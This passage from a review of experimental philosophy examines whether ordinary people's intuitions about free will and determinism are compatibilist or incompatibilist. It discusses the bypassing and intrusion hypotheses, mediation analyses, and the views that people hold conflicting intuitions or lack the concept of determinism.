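But the new text may have changed more than beliefs about bypassing. It told readers that people in Universe A make decisions, which many of Rose and Nichols's participants doubted. This could have made readers more willing to attribute free will, and they might then have agreed less with the bypassing statements. Even so, some people gave less incompatibilist answers after reading an accurate statement about determinism, as compatibilists would expect if misunderstanding contributes to incompatibilist answers.

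The correction also worked only partly. The share of people who made bypassing judgments about Universe A fell from 66% to 49% when they read that mental states have effects. Murray and Nahmias suggest that the original description strongly implies bypassing, and that readers did not know what to make of the conflicting information. Rose and Nichols reply that people find it hard to imagine determinism without bypassing because they think that real decisions must be undetermined.

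### Agreeing that the mind has an effect and that it has none

Björnsson thought that participants might understand the bypassing statements in different ways. "No effect" can mean that a person's wishes play no part in causing an action, which determinism does not imply. It can also mean that the wishes contribute nothing independent of what happened earlier. This is true in a sense in a determined universe, because earlier events completely cause the wishes.

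To separate the two meanings, Björnsson added a "throughpass" statement that earlier events usually cause an action by way of the agent's beliefs and desires: the events shape these, and these then produce the action. Anyone who thinks that mental states play no part in causing actions should reject it. Björnsson also removed the statement about control and shortened "end up being caused to do" to "do".

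The 155 participants read about Universe A and answered either the abstract questions or those about Bill. Bypassing and responsibility had a correlation of −0.63, so the statement about control had not created the correlation. But 122 participants agreed at least slightly with the throughpass statement. People who agreed with it more tended to have slightly higher bypassing scores (a correlation of 0.25), though the two should have been strongly negatively correlated. Agreement with the throughpass statement was almost unrelated to judgments of responsibility.

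Bypassing accounted for only part of the difference between the abstract and concrete questions. The direct effect, meaning the part not explained by bypassing, was 47% of the total, with a 95% interval of 14% to 69%. This does not contradict Nahmias and Murray's result, because they compared two abstract stories. Bill's crime might raise responsibility judgments for reasons unrelated to how people understand determinism.

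Björnsson's second experiment avoided this problem by comparing Universe A with Universe B, using only abstract questions. Among 109 participants, 77% of the effect on responsibility was direct rather than through bypassing, with an interval of 59% to 90%. When responsibility was the mediator instead, almost no direct effect on bypassing remained. These results support the order that Rose and Nichols proposed.

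However, they do not support Rose and Nichols's explanation of it. Björnsson asked participants whether people in the universe they had read about have beliefs about their situation and make decisions based on those beliefs. Models in which participants' denial of this led them to give the bypassing answers fitted the data badly. The throughpass statement also implies that people in Universe A have beliefs and wants, and most participants in the first experiment agreed with it.

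Björnsson instead proposes that people hold someone responsible when they see that person's motives as an important part of the explanation of what happened. What seems important depends on the question they have in mind. Asked why a house burned down, most people might mention the lightning that struck it, but a fire engineer might mention the missing lightning rod. Similarly, the description of Universe A encourages readers to explain everything by earlier events, back to the beginning of the universe, so that a person's motives are only intermediate links. Readers who explain actions this way may deny responsibility and say that motives have no effect, by which they mean no independent effect. A story about Bill's desire for his secretary leads readers to explain his action by his motives again, as they ordinarily would.

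On this account, readers can deny responsibility without misunderstanding determinism. Björnsson still thinks incompatibilism is probably a mistake, but a subtler one than Nahmias and Murray supposed. To show that it is a mistake, a compatibilist would have to argue that the everyday explanation is the one that matters for responsibility.

### What noise does to mediation

Cova defends the bypassing hypothesis by arguing that full mediation is too much to expect from imperfect questions. He simulated 200 participants, half in a deterministic condition and half in an indeterministic one. The condition set each participant's bypassing score within a range, and the free will score was the bypassing score plus −1, 0 or 1, so the condition affected free will only through bypassing. The analysis correctly found full mediation in that direction and not in the reverse.

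Cova then added small random errors to both scores. The new scores still correlated at 0.92 and 0.93 with the originals, but the analysis showed only partial mediation. When he made the bypassing scores much noisier, so that they correlated at only 0.62 with the originals, the search program that Rose and Nichols had used returned the wrong causal order.

A standard statistical result explains the loss of full mediation. Let V be the true variation in bypassing among people in the same condition, and E the variation due to random error in measuring it. The estimate of b shrinks on average to λb, where

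λ = V/(V + E)

The total effect c and the effect on bypassing a stay the same on average. The estimated direct effect therefore becomes

c′ + (1 − λ)ab

The invented example with a = 1.5 and b = −0.8 had no direct effect. If half the measured variation within each condition is noise, λ is 0.5 and the estimate of b is −0.4. Half the effect would then appear to be direct, even though all of it passes through bypassing.

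The same formula gives the amount of noise required for Cova's defence to work. If mediation were actually full, λ would have to be 0.53 to produce the 47% direct effect in Björnsson's first experiment and 0.23 to produce the 77% in his second. In the second case, more than three quarters of the variation in bypassing scores within each condition would have to be error. Careless answers are unlikely to explain this much error, because participants in the first experiment answered the three bypassing statements quite consistently. But a participant who understood all three statements in an unintended way would also answer them consistently.

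Cova thinks many participants did understand them this way. People often distinguish what someone really cares about from desires that seem foreign to him, such as one induced by a hypnotist. Participants might therefore agree that what a man wants has no effect on his action, taking this to mean what he really wants, and also agree that events acted through his desires. This would explain the positive correlation with the throughpass statement.

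Cova looked for evidence in his experiment in which Bill kills the neuroscientist's aunt. This Bill is not the murderer in Universe A. Besides the versions with the money and the irresistible urge, the experiment had one in which the neuroscientist takes control of Bill's body. Participants rated the statements from −3 to 3. The table combines the versions in which Bill hates the aunt with those in which they are friends, weighting each by its number of participants.

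| How the neuroscientist gets Bill to kill | Bypassing | Throughpass |
|---|---|---|
| Controls his body | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Gives him an irresistible urge | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Offers him money | −1.35 | 0.69 |

People tended to agree that Bill's mental states had no effect even when an implanted urge made him kill, which suggests that they were thinking of what he really wanted. The throughpass statement worked badly, since participants agreed with it slightly even when the neuroscientist controlled Bill's body directly, and agreed with it more in the urge case than in the money case. Cova concludes that the statement measures how far outside forces act on someone, so defenders of the hypothesis should not worry that throughpass scores did not run opposite to bypassing scores.

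This is a serious problem for Björnsson's most surprising result, but it also makes the bypassing scores harder to use as evidence of a mistake. Nahmias and Murray took agreement with the statements to mean that people thought mental states had no effect. If many participants meant only that the agent's deepest wishes had no effect, or no independent effect, their scores do not show that they made that mistake. Cova can say that it is still a mistake to think determinism cuts a person's deepest wishes out of action. But he would need evidence that people think this about ordinary determined agents, and the men in his experiment act under someone else's influence.

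Cova also argues that the bypassing hypothesis explains more than its rival, including the answers about the Ertans and the abstract-concrete contrast. He doubts that Rose and Nichols's causal order makes psychological sense, since a real incompatibilist would not need bypassing as a further reason to deny free will. But on their account, people agree with the bypassing statements to express the thought that nobody in Universe A makes real decisions, not to give a further reason.

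### Humans and computers

In *Free Will and the Scientific Vision*, Knobe takes the bypassing answers to reveal how people ordinarily understand human action. He contrasts two pictures of the mind. In the "scientific vision", the mind is a collection of states and processes that together produce behaviour, like a piece of software. In the "transcendence vision", beliefs and desires advise the self as ministers advise a queen, but the self then decides freely, and nothing causes its decision.

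If people hold the transcendence vision, they should think that determinism would disrupt human action but not ordinary mechanisms. Knobe tested this with 41 people who had read about Universe A. Some rated how much they agreed that people's beliefs and values there have no effect on what they end up being caused to do. Others rated a similar statement about computers' programs and data. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 5.4 for people and 3.6 for computers.

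A second study, with 40 participants, compared actions with facial expressions. Agreement that beliefs and values have no effect on actions averaged 5.7, while agreement that emotions have no effect on facial expressions averaged 3.5. Under the transcendence vision, emotions would still affect faces in a determined universe, because fear can make someone grimace without any choice.

In 2025, Knobe used the comparison with computers to argue that people sincerely hold an extreme view of human action. He added that people think someone in a determined universe could crave ice cream and give in, but could not crave it and resist. They seem to see determinism as a threat to self-control as well as moral responsibility.

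These results rule out the simplest version of the bypassing hypothesis, in which people think that causes in general stop working if they have earlier causes. But Nahmias had made the narrower proposal that mechanical descriptions of people seem to leave out their minds. A program is already part of a computer's mechanism, so there is no reason to think a complete mechanical explanation would leave it out. The contrast between humans and computers therefore fits Nahmias's proposal as well as Knobe's. The averages for computers and faces were also only slightly below the midpoint of 4, so some participants may have misunderstood causation more generally.

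An earlier survey by Nahmias provides some evidence against the transcendence vision. He asked 99 students to imagine the universe starting again and again from the same conditions with the same laws, and to say whether everything would happen the same way each time. Forty-two said yes about lightning striking a tree, 36 about a woman choosing vanilla ice cream and 36 about a woman deciding to steal a necklace. Only nine said that the lightning would strike again but the human choices would differ. If most people thought that human action alone is exempt from causation, many more should have given this answer.

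The survey is hard to reconcile with Nichols and Knobe's finding that 90% of participants thought our universe resembles the one where only human decisions are undetermined. Nahmias's question may have hidden some transcendence beliefs, because a student could say no about the lightning by assuming that people elsewhere in the universe would choose differently. But Nichols and Knobe offered only two universes, both with deterministic weather. Neither matched the view that lightning and decisions are both unpredictable, and someone who held that view would probably choose the universe with some indeterminism.

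*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, a reply to Knobe's chapter, considers a technology that predicts people's decisions from their brain states with 100% accuracy. Sam Harris used a similar scenario in a 2012 book to argue that free will is an illusion. People who hold the transcendence vision, in which the self is outside the causal order, should say that such a technology is impossible or that it would show that nobody has free will. Anyone who thinks the technology is possible and still considers people free does not seem to hold that vision.

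## Whether people fail to accept the determinism in the story

Bypassing could lead a compatibilist to answer like an incompatibilist. Incompatibilists have a similar explanation for why people call a determined agent free. According to the intrusion hypothesis, many of these people tacitly assume that the agent might act otherwise, although the story rules it out. Someone who calls Jeremy free while imagining that he might not rob the bank is judging a man in an undetermined world, so the answer does not show that the person thinks freedom and determinism can coexist.

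Readers fill in details of any story. For example, they may picture Jeremy wearing a mask, which the story does not mention but allows. David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Shaun Nichols called this "importing" in 2017 and distinguished it from intrusion, in which the added detail contradicts the story. They expected intrusion to be common because most people believe that human actions are undetermined. They found intrusion in six studies that used stories about neuroscientists who can predict everything a person will do.

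### People and robots

The three then joined Thomas Nadelhoffer to look for intrusion in the stories first used to argue for natural compatibilism. In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, 2020), they analysed answers from 1,296 Americans recruited online, each of whom read one of twelve versions. Some versions described the computer that predicts everything, and others the universe that repeats itself exactly. In the concrete versions, Jeremy robs a bank or saves a child, while the abstract versions mention no particular act. Six versions replaced the human with a robot, because the researchers expected people to find it easier to think of a robot as determined.

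As in the original study, participants first said whether the scenario was possible (66% said it was not) and then imagined that it was real. They rated a series of statements and estimated the chance that Jeremy would do something the computer had not predicted, on a slider from 0 ("very unlikely") to 100 ("very likely"). If the story is true, he has no chance of doing anything else, so the researchers counted every answer above zero as intrusion.

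The table combines the stories about people with those about robots. Participants count as affirming free will if they gave three statements, such as that Jeremy freely decided to rob the bank, an average rating of at least 5 out of 7.

| Stories | Put the chance above zero | Affirmed free will, among those who answered zero | Affirmed free will, among those who answered above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
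| Concrete | 50% | 27% | 52% |
| Abstract | 64% | 13% | 45% |

In the concrete stories, half the participants put the chance that the agent would do something else at zero, and half put it above zero. About 40% of all participants affirmed free will, and about 14% of the total affirmed it and also put the chance at zero. Roughly two thirds of the answers that looked compatibilist therefore came from people who thought the agent might do something else.

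In their review, Inarimori and colleagues instead report that 79% of people who read a concrete story gave compatibilist answers, and that 27% did so while putting the chance at zero. But 79% is the sum of 27% and 52%, which cannot be added because they are percentages of different groups of people.

The stories about robots lower every figure in the table, since few people think that robots have free will. Among those who read about a human and answered zero, 39% affirmed free will. This is lower than the 48% in Cova's re-analysis, perhaps because the 39% figure includes the abstract stories. In both analyses, fewer than half of those who fully accepted the prediction affirmed free will, although in Cova's most of them still leaned towards holding the agent responsible.

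The usual kind of comprehension check did not detect this problem. Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked whether the computer in the story can deduce everything that will happen, and 93% of participants passed. Some may even have understood what this implies for Jeremy but not kept it in mind when they judged him.

### What an answer above zero means

A compatibilist could object that participants had a conditional ability in mind, and that by "a chance that Jeremy would not rob the bank" they meant that he would have done something else if his upbringing had been different. Nadelhoffer and colleagues reply that almost everything would then have a chance of happening, whether or not the world is determined, so saying that something had a chance would be uninformative. They add that a robot would also have done something different if its past had been different, so the conditional reading does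 not explain why people gave robots a lower chance than human beings. Both replies are good, and ordinary usage supports the first, since few people would say that a train has a chance of leaving late because it would have left late if the driver had been ill.

The replies work less well for some of the other statements in the study. One said that Jeremy has the ability to change his mind about robbing the bank, and many compatibilists would agree with this even if his actions are determined. The researchers combined it with four similar statements, one of which said that there was at least a slight chance he would not rob the bank. People answered all five very consistently (Cronbach's alpha was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1). The researchers infer that people took all five to be about the unconditional ability, since that is the natural way to understand "slight chance". But this consistency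 shows only that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest, which they could do while understanding the statements differently.

People also use the word "chance" to express their own uncertainty. If a coin has already landed under a cup, we still say there is a 50% chance that it shows heads, even though the outcome is already fixed. Similarly, a participant might accept that the laws of nature fix what Jeremy will do but doubt that any machine could work it out. Among those who read the concrete stories, 77% thought the computer scenario was impossible, compared with 56% for the repeating universe. The computer scenario also led people to give higher chances. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that the repeating universe conveys determinism more convincingly, but doubt that a computer could make the prediction would produce the same pattern.

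The answers about robots also suggest that the above-zero answers had more than one cause. If they came mainly from the belief that humans are undetermined, replacing Jeremy with a robot should have removed most of them. But in the concrete stories, the difference between people and robots accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the chance answers, compared with about 9% for the difference between the computer and the repeating universe. Some participants apparently doubted the scenario whether it involved a person or a robot. Turri's participants likewise put the probability of an "inevitable" outcome well below 100%.

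The scoring rule is also crude. It treats an answer of 1 the same as an answer of 100, and a participant can easily leave a slider slightly above zero. It can also err in the other direction. Zero meant "very unlikely" rather than "impossible", so someone who thought Jeremy had a remote chance of doing otherwise could reasonably have chosen it.

An answer above zero conflicts with the story, so the researchers are right to be wary of what such a person says about free will. But the answer may reflect doubt about a machine or a careless response rather than a belief that human choices are not determined. The 50% figure is therefore an uncertain estimate of how many people made the mistake the hypothesis describes.

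### Whether the chance or the freedom comes first

The intrusion hypothesis is most damaging to compatibilists if people call Jeremy free because they think he might do otherwise. The analysis in the 2020 paper points to the opposite order. Nadelhoffer and colleagues used mediation analysis, the method that Nahmias and Murray had applied to bypassing. In the concrete stories about the computer, replacing the man with a robot changed the free will ratings by −0.595 and the chance answers by −0.140, both in standardised units. A change of one unit in free will went with a change of 0.236 in the chance answers. The indirect effect through free will is therefore

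−0.595 × 0.236 ≈ −0.140

which equals the whole effect on the chance answers. In other words, people gave robots a lower chance of doing otherwise to exactly the extent that they considered robots less free.

In the reverse analysis, holding the answers about chance constant shrank the robot's effect on judgments of free will only from −0.595 to −0.573, so differences in the perceived chance of doing otherwise explain very little of why people call human beings free and robots unfree. The researchers found that judgments of free will were the mediator in the other stories too, and they conclude that people's ordinary view of human agency leads them to misrepresent the scenario. Yet they also describe the belief in chance as "a driving force" behind judgments of freedom, which would make the belief a cause of those judgments rather than a result.

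The order matters because Rose and Nichols had defended incompatibilist answers by arguing that people deny free will before they infer bypassing. A compatibilist can likewise argue that intrusion does not explain away the judgment that Jeremy is free if people make that judgment first and then conclude that he might do otherwise.

An incompatibilist can reasonably reply that someone who infers "he might do otherwise" from "he is free" seems to assume that freedom requires open alternatives, as many incompatibilists believe. The inference would then be evidence of an incompatibilist idea of freedom, even though it was not the source of the judgment about Jeremy. But the data do not show that people make this inference. As with bypassing, the analysis assumes a causal order and cannot establish it, and people's general view of what human beings are like could affect both answers.

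### Four statements about Universe A

Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, replaced the slider with statements that describe the mistake more directly. Their first study used Nichols and Knobe's Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause John's decision to have French fries. All 292 participants had passed the usual comprehension check. Each rated, from 1 to 7, two statements about free will and blame and four about one possible misunderstanding. The 92 participants in the intrusion group rated statements to this effect:

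1. People in Universe A could have decided differently even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same.
2. There was a slight chance that John could have chosen not to have fries.
3. At the very moment he decided to have fries, it was open to John to choose not to.
4. John could have decided against the fries even though his decision was completely caused.

Of these participants, 67% agreed with at least one statement. Those who agreed more strongly were also more likely to say that people in Universe A can be blameworthy (a correlation of 0.70) and that they can have free will (0.81). In a second study, about Jeremy and the computer, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.61.

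The first statement, that the past could have been the same and the decision different, is a good test, because nobody who accepts the description of Universe A should believe it. The fourth is much less fair, because compatibilists who accept the conditional analysis of "could" think that a person often could have decided otherwise even though his decision was completely caused. Someone who agrees with this statement may be a compatibilist of this kind, and counting the agreement as an error assumes that such compatibilists are wrong. Counting it as an error could also raise the correlation, since they will naturally agree both with this statement and that John can have free will.

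However, the fourth statement cannot account for most of the result. People answered all four very consistently (an alpha of 0.94), so those who agreed with the fourth usually agreed with the first. When the researchers counted people as making the error only if their average answer was above the midpoint, the share fell from 67% to 57%. In the study about Jeremy, it was 71% by this stricter rule. The size of the correlations is harder to interpret, because participants saw the intrusion statements mixed in random order with those about free will and blame, and some may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

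The first study also found less support for incompatibilism than the original experiment, in which 86% of participants said that nobody in Universe A could be fully responsible. Across all the groups in the first study, 58% agreed that a person there could be morally blameworthy for doing wrong, and only 30% disagreed. The new statement did not include the word "fully", which may explain part of the change. On free will, 50% agreed that people in Universe A could have it and 42% disagreed. Only about half of the participants thought our world was more like Universe B, where human decisions are undetermined, compared with 90% in the original.

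Nadelhoffer and colleagues nevertheless do not treat these answers as support for compatibilism, because so many participants misunderstood the story. Misunderstandings that favour incompatibilism were even more common. Of the participants who rated statements about bypassing, 98% agreed with at least one, as did 95% of those who rated statements about fatalism. Each participant saw only one set of statements, so the study could not show what happens when the same person makes more than one kind of mistake.

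### People who avoid both intrusion and bypassing

In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer gave all three kinds of statement to each of 556 participants, who read one of seven stories from earlier research, including those about Jeremy, Universe A, the repeating universe and Jim's closed universe. This time there were two intrusion statements. For Jeremy, one said there was at least a slight chance that he could have chosen not to rob the bank even if everything beforehand, including the laws of nature, had been exactly the same. The other said that he could have chosen not to at the exact moment of his decision.

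Judged by their average answers, 55% of participants made the intrusion error, 69% made the bypassing error and 82% mistook determinism for fatalism. The next table shows how the first two errors were related to ratings of free will and moral responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Errors | Free will | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusion nor bypassing | 4.16 | 5.39 |
| Bypassing without intrusion | 2.69 | 3.61 |
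| Intrusion without bypassing | 5.26 | 5.64 |
| Both | 5.31 | 5.38 |

People who made the bypassing error gave much lower ratings of freedom and responsibility, but only if they did not also make the intrusion error. Those who made both errors gave about the same ratings as those who made only the intrusion error. Murray and colleagues conclude that intrusion outweighs bypassing when people judge whether someone is free.

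The first row matters most for the dispute about natural compatibilism, because it describes people who neither treated Jeremy's options as open (intrusion) nor treated his mind as having no effect on what he did (bypassing). On average, they were undecided about whether he had free will (95% interval 3.78 to 4.55) but clearly leaned towards holding him responsible (4.98 to 5.79). Among people who avoided bypassing, those who showed intrusion rated free will more than a point higher than those who did not, but responsibility only a quarter of a point higher. Intrusion may therefore explain many judgments that a determined agent is free, but it does not seem to explain why people hold him responsible.

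This evidence has limits. The counts in the paper imply that only 71 people avoided both errors, and 55 of them still agreed with the fatalistic statements, such as that Jeremy will rob the bank "no matter what". Only 16 participants, less than 3%, avoided all three errors. But agreeing with the fatalistic statements had no detectable effect on judgments, and believing that an act was fated should make people less willing to blame the agent. A more serious worry is that people who understand such stories may differ from others in ways that also affect their views about responsibility.

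Murray and colleagues consider whether participants who agreed with the intrusion statements might have been expressing only uncertainty about what Jeremy would do. They point out that 36% of participants agreed with both the intrusion and the bypassing statements. If these people meant only that, as far as Jeremy knew, he might or might not rob the bank, they should also have said that the choice was up to him, which the bypassing statements deny. They also found that stronger agreement with the intrusion statements went with weaker agreement with the bypassing statements, as one would expect if both concerned what was really open to the agent.

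The second point is weak because the association was small. The first shows that many people contradicted themselves by saying both that another choice was open to Jeremy and that what he did was not up to him. Murray and colleagues suspect that such people lack a concept of determinism. But participants may also have judged each statement separately and loosely, agreeing with whatever sounded right about a man whose future a computer had predicted. If so, their agreement with the intrusion statements is weak evidence that they firmly believe the future is open.

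### Abstract stories have more intrusion

The intrusion hypothesis is least able to explain the contrast between abstract and concrete questions. If intrusion explained why people are more willing to hold Bill responsible than to hold people in general responsible, readers should keep more possibilities open when they think about Bill. Nadelhoffer and colleagues found the reverse: 64% of participants put the chance of a different outcome above zero in the abstract stories, and 50% did in the concrete ones. These figures include stories about robots, but Inarimori and colleagues report the same pattern in the stories about human beings. Intrusion was therefore more common in the abstract stories, which usually draw fewer compatibilist answers.

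The researchers had not expected this. Their hunch is that an abstract story leaves more for readers to fill in, so readers are more likely to bring in their belief that human action is undetermined, whereas the details of a concrete story partly prevent this. Even if they are right, something other than intrusion must make people more willing to hold Bill responsible, and its effect must outweigh the difference in intrusion.

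The later studies do not remove the difficulty. Participants agreed more with the intrusion statements, on average, for Jeremy's robbery (4.82) than for Universe A (4.04), and they also gave more compatibilist answers about Jeremy. However, Jeremy's story describes determinism through a computer's prediction and Universe A through complete causation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a concrete case. The hypothesis could explain why the computer story draws more compatibilist answers than other descriptions of determinism without explaining why answers about Bill differ from answers about people in general.

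### Free will no matter what

In 2013, Feltz and Millan proposed a more radical explanation of compatibilist answers. On their "free will no matter what" hypothesis, many people attribute freedom and responsibility to an agent whatever a story says about his world. Such people would call a man free if his act was determined, and even if it was fated to happen regardless of what he wanted. Inarimori and colleagues explain that this is not compatibilism as philosophers understand it. Compatibilists usually require an agent's mental states to play a suitable part in producing the action, for example by making the agent responsive to reasons, and Feltz and Millan argue that fate would break this connection.

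Researchers tested the hypothesis with stories about fated actions. In one, biblical scholars believe that God knows every decision lifetimes before anyone makes it, and that once God knows of an event it will definitely occur. John wants to marry his lover, so he murders his wife. Participants were asked to assume that the scholars were right and that God's knowledge had made it impossible for John not to kill her. On average, participants still attributed free will and responsibility to agents in such stories. Those who did also tended to attribute free will and responsibility to agents in a determined world.

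However, the story does not clearly describe fate in the required sense, because nothing in it indicates that John would have killed his wife even if he had loved her. He kills her because he wants to marry someone else, and God may know this in advance only because God knows what John will want and decide. Participants could therefore have understood the story as another description of determinism, as Björnsson has suggested, and a compatibilist can consistently call John responsible on that reading.

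James Andow and Florian Cova made a similar objection in 2016 and tested it. They found that people who considered the agent in a fated story free and responsible often also thought his mental states had helped cause what he did. When Andow and Cova stated explicitly that the agent's mental states played no causal role, most participants no longer attributed free will or responsibility to him.

These answers count strongly against the claim that most people attribute free will no matter what. People deny that an agent is free when his mind plays no part in his action, as compatibilist theories say they should. Libertarians would deny it too, because they also think a free action must come from the agent's own decision. Someone could therefore deny that the fated John is free and still call Jeremy free only because they imagine that Jeremy might have decided to stay at home.

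## The views that people hold both intuitions, or neither

The bypassing and intrusion hypotheses both assume that people have one real view about freedom and determinism, and that misunderstanding produces the answers that conflict with it. But the same person might sincerely have both a compatibilist and an incompatibilist intuition, and Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that most people do. People might also understand determinism too poorly to have any intuition about it, and Murray and colleagues argue that ordinary people have neither intuition.

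### Two intuitions in the same person

A person's intuitions can differ from the answer they finally give. Knobe illustrates this with a town that bans making music at home after midnight near other people. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. Knobe felt that she had broken the rule, because she did what its words forbid, but also that she had not, because she disturbed nobody. A survey that made him choose would record only one reaction. In 2019 Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people, and about half said that an agent in a determined universe has free will. If Knobe is right, many people in each half also felt drawn to the other answer.

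Nichols and Knobe's original experiment gives some reason to think that many people would give both answers. Each participant answered only one question, but the researchers assigned participants at random, so the two groups should have been similar. If 86% of people would give the incompatibilist answer to the abstract question and 72% would give the compatibilist answer about Bill, then at least 86 + 72 − 100 = 58% would give both. This minimum depends heavily on the first figure, however. When Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked whether people in Universe A could be blameworthy, only 30% disagreed, which lowers the minimum to 2%.

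Knobe also has a theoretical argument that people hold both intuitions. Psychologists often explain disagreement about philosophical cases by two mental processes that operate in everyone. In one such case, the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. On one theory, a process that estimates the consequences favours pushing, while another attaches a negative value to pushing someone. If both processes run in the same person, she will have both intuitions. She would have only one if the first process to finish stopped the other, but Knobe finds this implausible for the theories researchers have proposed.

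Knobe does not identify the two processes for free will, which weakens the argument. He and Nichols once proposed that emotion produces the compatibilist answers, but later studies found that emotion has little effect. A better candidate is Björnsson's proposal that people explain an action by the agent's motives or by earlier events, depending on which the story emphasizes. Inarimori and colleagues treat this as a version of the view that people have both intuitions, because people can give either answer without misunderstanding determinism.

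The most direct evidence comes from questions that let people express both intuitions. Knobe re-analysed a study in which Oisín Deery and colleagues asked people to rate separate statements for each view. One statement was that deciding on the basis of my own values is enough to make me the ultimate source of my decisions. Another was that I must also have had the final say about what my values were. Each view had four statements, and most participants agreed, on average, with both sets. Those who agreed more with one set also tended to agree more with the other.

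Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which would produce the same pattern. An experiment by Vilius Dranseika, which Knobe also cites, avoids this problem, though it concerns a different puzzle, in which the owner of a ship gradually replaces all its planks and then builds a second ship from the old ones. Participants could answer that only the repaired ship is the original, that only the rebuilt one is, that it makes sense to say either, or that it makes sense to say neither. Most chose "either". A similar question about Universe A would test Knobe's view better than asking people to rate statements.

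People who chose both answers might not be contradicting themselves, because they might mean something different by "free" in each. In *Freedom From What?*, Simmons, Rehren and colleagues hypothesised that people who call a determined agent free are thinking of freedom from constraint rather than freedom from determination. If so, one person could consistently say that Jeremy is free in one sense but not in the other. Knobe accepts that some pairs of apparently conflicting intuitions may both be true. For example, people agree that a man whose character changes completely after an accident is in a sense still the same man, but ultimately is not.

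Knobe describes the evidence for his hypothesis that people have both compatibilist and incompatibilist intuitions as moderate. If it is correct, survey percentages reflect how people resolve a conflict in a few seconds, not which intuitions they have. People who do well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer give more incompatibilist answers about free will, and Knobe thinks they probably have the compatibilist intuition too but respond differently to the conflict. This is possible, but the finding does not show that they have both intuitions.

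### A missing concept

Murray and colleagues base their view on the study in which 556 people rated statements about bypassing, fatalism and intrusion. By their average ratings, 22% of participants made one of these errors, 40% made two and 34% made all three. A participant who made all three would typically agree that it makes no sense to say Jeremy made his own choice, that Jeremy will rob the bank no matter what, and that he could have chosen not to rob it even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same.

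Murray and colleagues conclude that people probably lack the concept of determinism. In outline, their argument is:

1. People's judgments about a determined agent are evidence of compatibilist or incompatibilist intuitions only if they respond to the determinism in the story.
2. People can respond to it only if they have the concept of determinism.
3. Anyone who has the concept can draw its central implications. Given the same past and laws, a determined agent could not have acted differently, but his decisions still affect what he does.
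4. Most participants cannot draw these implications.
5. Therefore their judgments are not evidence of either kind of intuition.

A critic could reply that the stories are unclear and that people would draw the right implications from better ones. Murray and colleagues respond that they used seven stories that describe determinism in several ways, and they doubt that anyone could describe it better without technical language. They add that if the stories are unclear, the earlier studies that used them are not good evidence about people's intuitions either.

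The overlap between the errors also suggests that many participants had no definite picture of the agent's world. Of the 556 participants, 382 made the bypassing error and 305 made the intrusion error. If the two errors were unrelated, about 210 people (382 × 305/556) would make both, and 202 did. Someone who thinks that Jeremy's choice is not really his own should rarely think that another choice was open to him, but participants who made the bypassing error were almost as likely as the others to make the intrusion error.

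Some of the answers are less contradictory than they look. In Greek myth, Oedipus can choose which road to take, but he is fated to kill his father whichever he chooses. A participant who thought of Jeremy this way could consistently agree that Jeremy could have chosen not to rob the bank and that he would have robbed it anyway. This participant would have misunderstood determinism but would have a coherent idea of fate. Fate does not explain all the contradictory answers, because someone who thinks that Jeremy could have chosen differently should not also say that it makes no sense to call the choice his own.

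One can also dispute whether these errors show that people lack the concept of determinism. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued that a person can have the concept of arthritis while wrongly believing that it occurs outside the joints, because he belongs to a community that uses the word correctly. Murray and colleagues reply that people do not ordinarily talk about determinism, so there is no such community to rely on. They add that people can learn about arthritis from experience, but nobody can perceive whether the world is determined. On their view, people would have to learn what determinism is from an explanation, which would also tell them what it implies.

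This reply is not fully convincing, because people can make basic errors with a concept they clearly have. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants judged that a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. That cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But we would not normally conclude that the participants had no concept of probability.

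People could also hold a view that conflicts with determinism without having the concept of determinism. Someone who thinks a choice is free only if they could have chosen differently with everything before it the same is committed to incompatibilism, even if they have never thought about a determined world. Nadelhoffer and colleagues themselves wrote that the close association between intrusion and judgments of freedom suggests that common sense is partly incompatibilist. If they are right, ordinary people have at least part of a relevant view.

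### Which misunderstanding matters more

Murray and colleagues found that intrusion was much more closely related to judgments than bypassing was. After allowing for the other factors in their analysis, intrusion accounted for about 44% of the remaining variation in ratings of free will, and bypassing for about 5%. For moral responsibility, the figures were 22% and 6%.

A Japanese study, Inarimori, Haruki and Miyazono's *Folk Intuitions about Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, reached the opposite conclusion. It analysed answers from 999 adults who had read or watched a description of a determined universe. They judged whether Takashi, who poisons his wife to be with another woman, had free will and was morally responsible. They also rated statements about bypassing and intrusion, and how much they wanted him to be blamed and punished. Bypassing significantly influenced judgments of free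 will and responsibility even after the researchers allowed for the other factors, while intrusion had limited influence. The wish to punish was also closely associated with these judgments.

The difference may be partly due to the questions. Murray and colleagues asked whether people in the scenario can act freely and be responsible, whereas the Japanese participants judged one murderer. The studies also used different languages and different statements, so it is hard to say which differences mattered. In their 2024 review, Inarimori and colleagues suggest that researchers might calculate how much each error affects people's answers, then predict what people would say without the errors. That would be difficult if the effects vary this much between studies.

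### The 2025 exchange

In May 2025 Murray described the inconsistent answers in a comment on Knobe's essay about incompatibilist intuitions. Using Knobe's comparison with beliefs about abortion, Murray said his participants were more like people who say that abortion violates the fetus's right to life but does not involve killing anything. He thought the natural conclusion was that such people do not really know what they are talking about. He inferred that there is no ordinary view of determinism, and therefore no ordinary compatibilism or incompatibilism.

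Knobe replied that he expected inconsistent answers because people have both intuitions. Murray then said that people may contradict themselves either because they have conflicting intuitions about determinism and agency, or because they have no concept of determinism unless they have taken a philosophy class. Knobe favours the first explanation and Murray the second, although they agree that rewriting the stories would not help.

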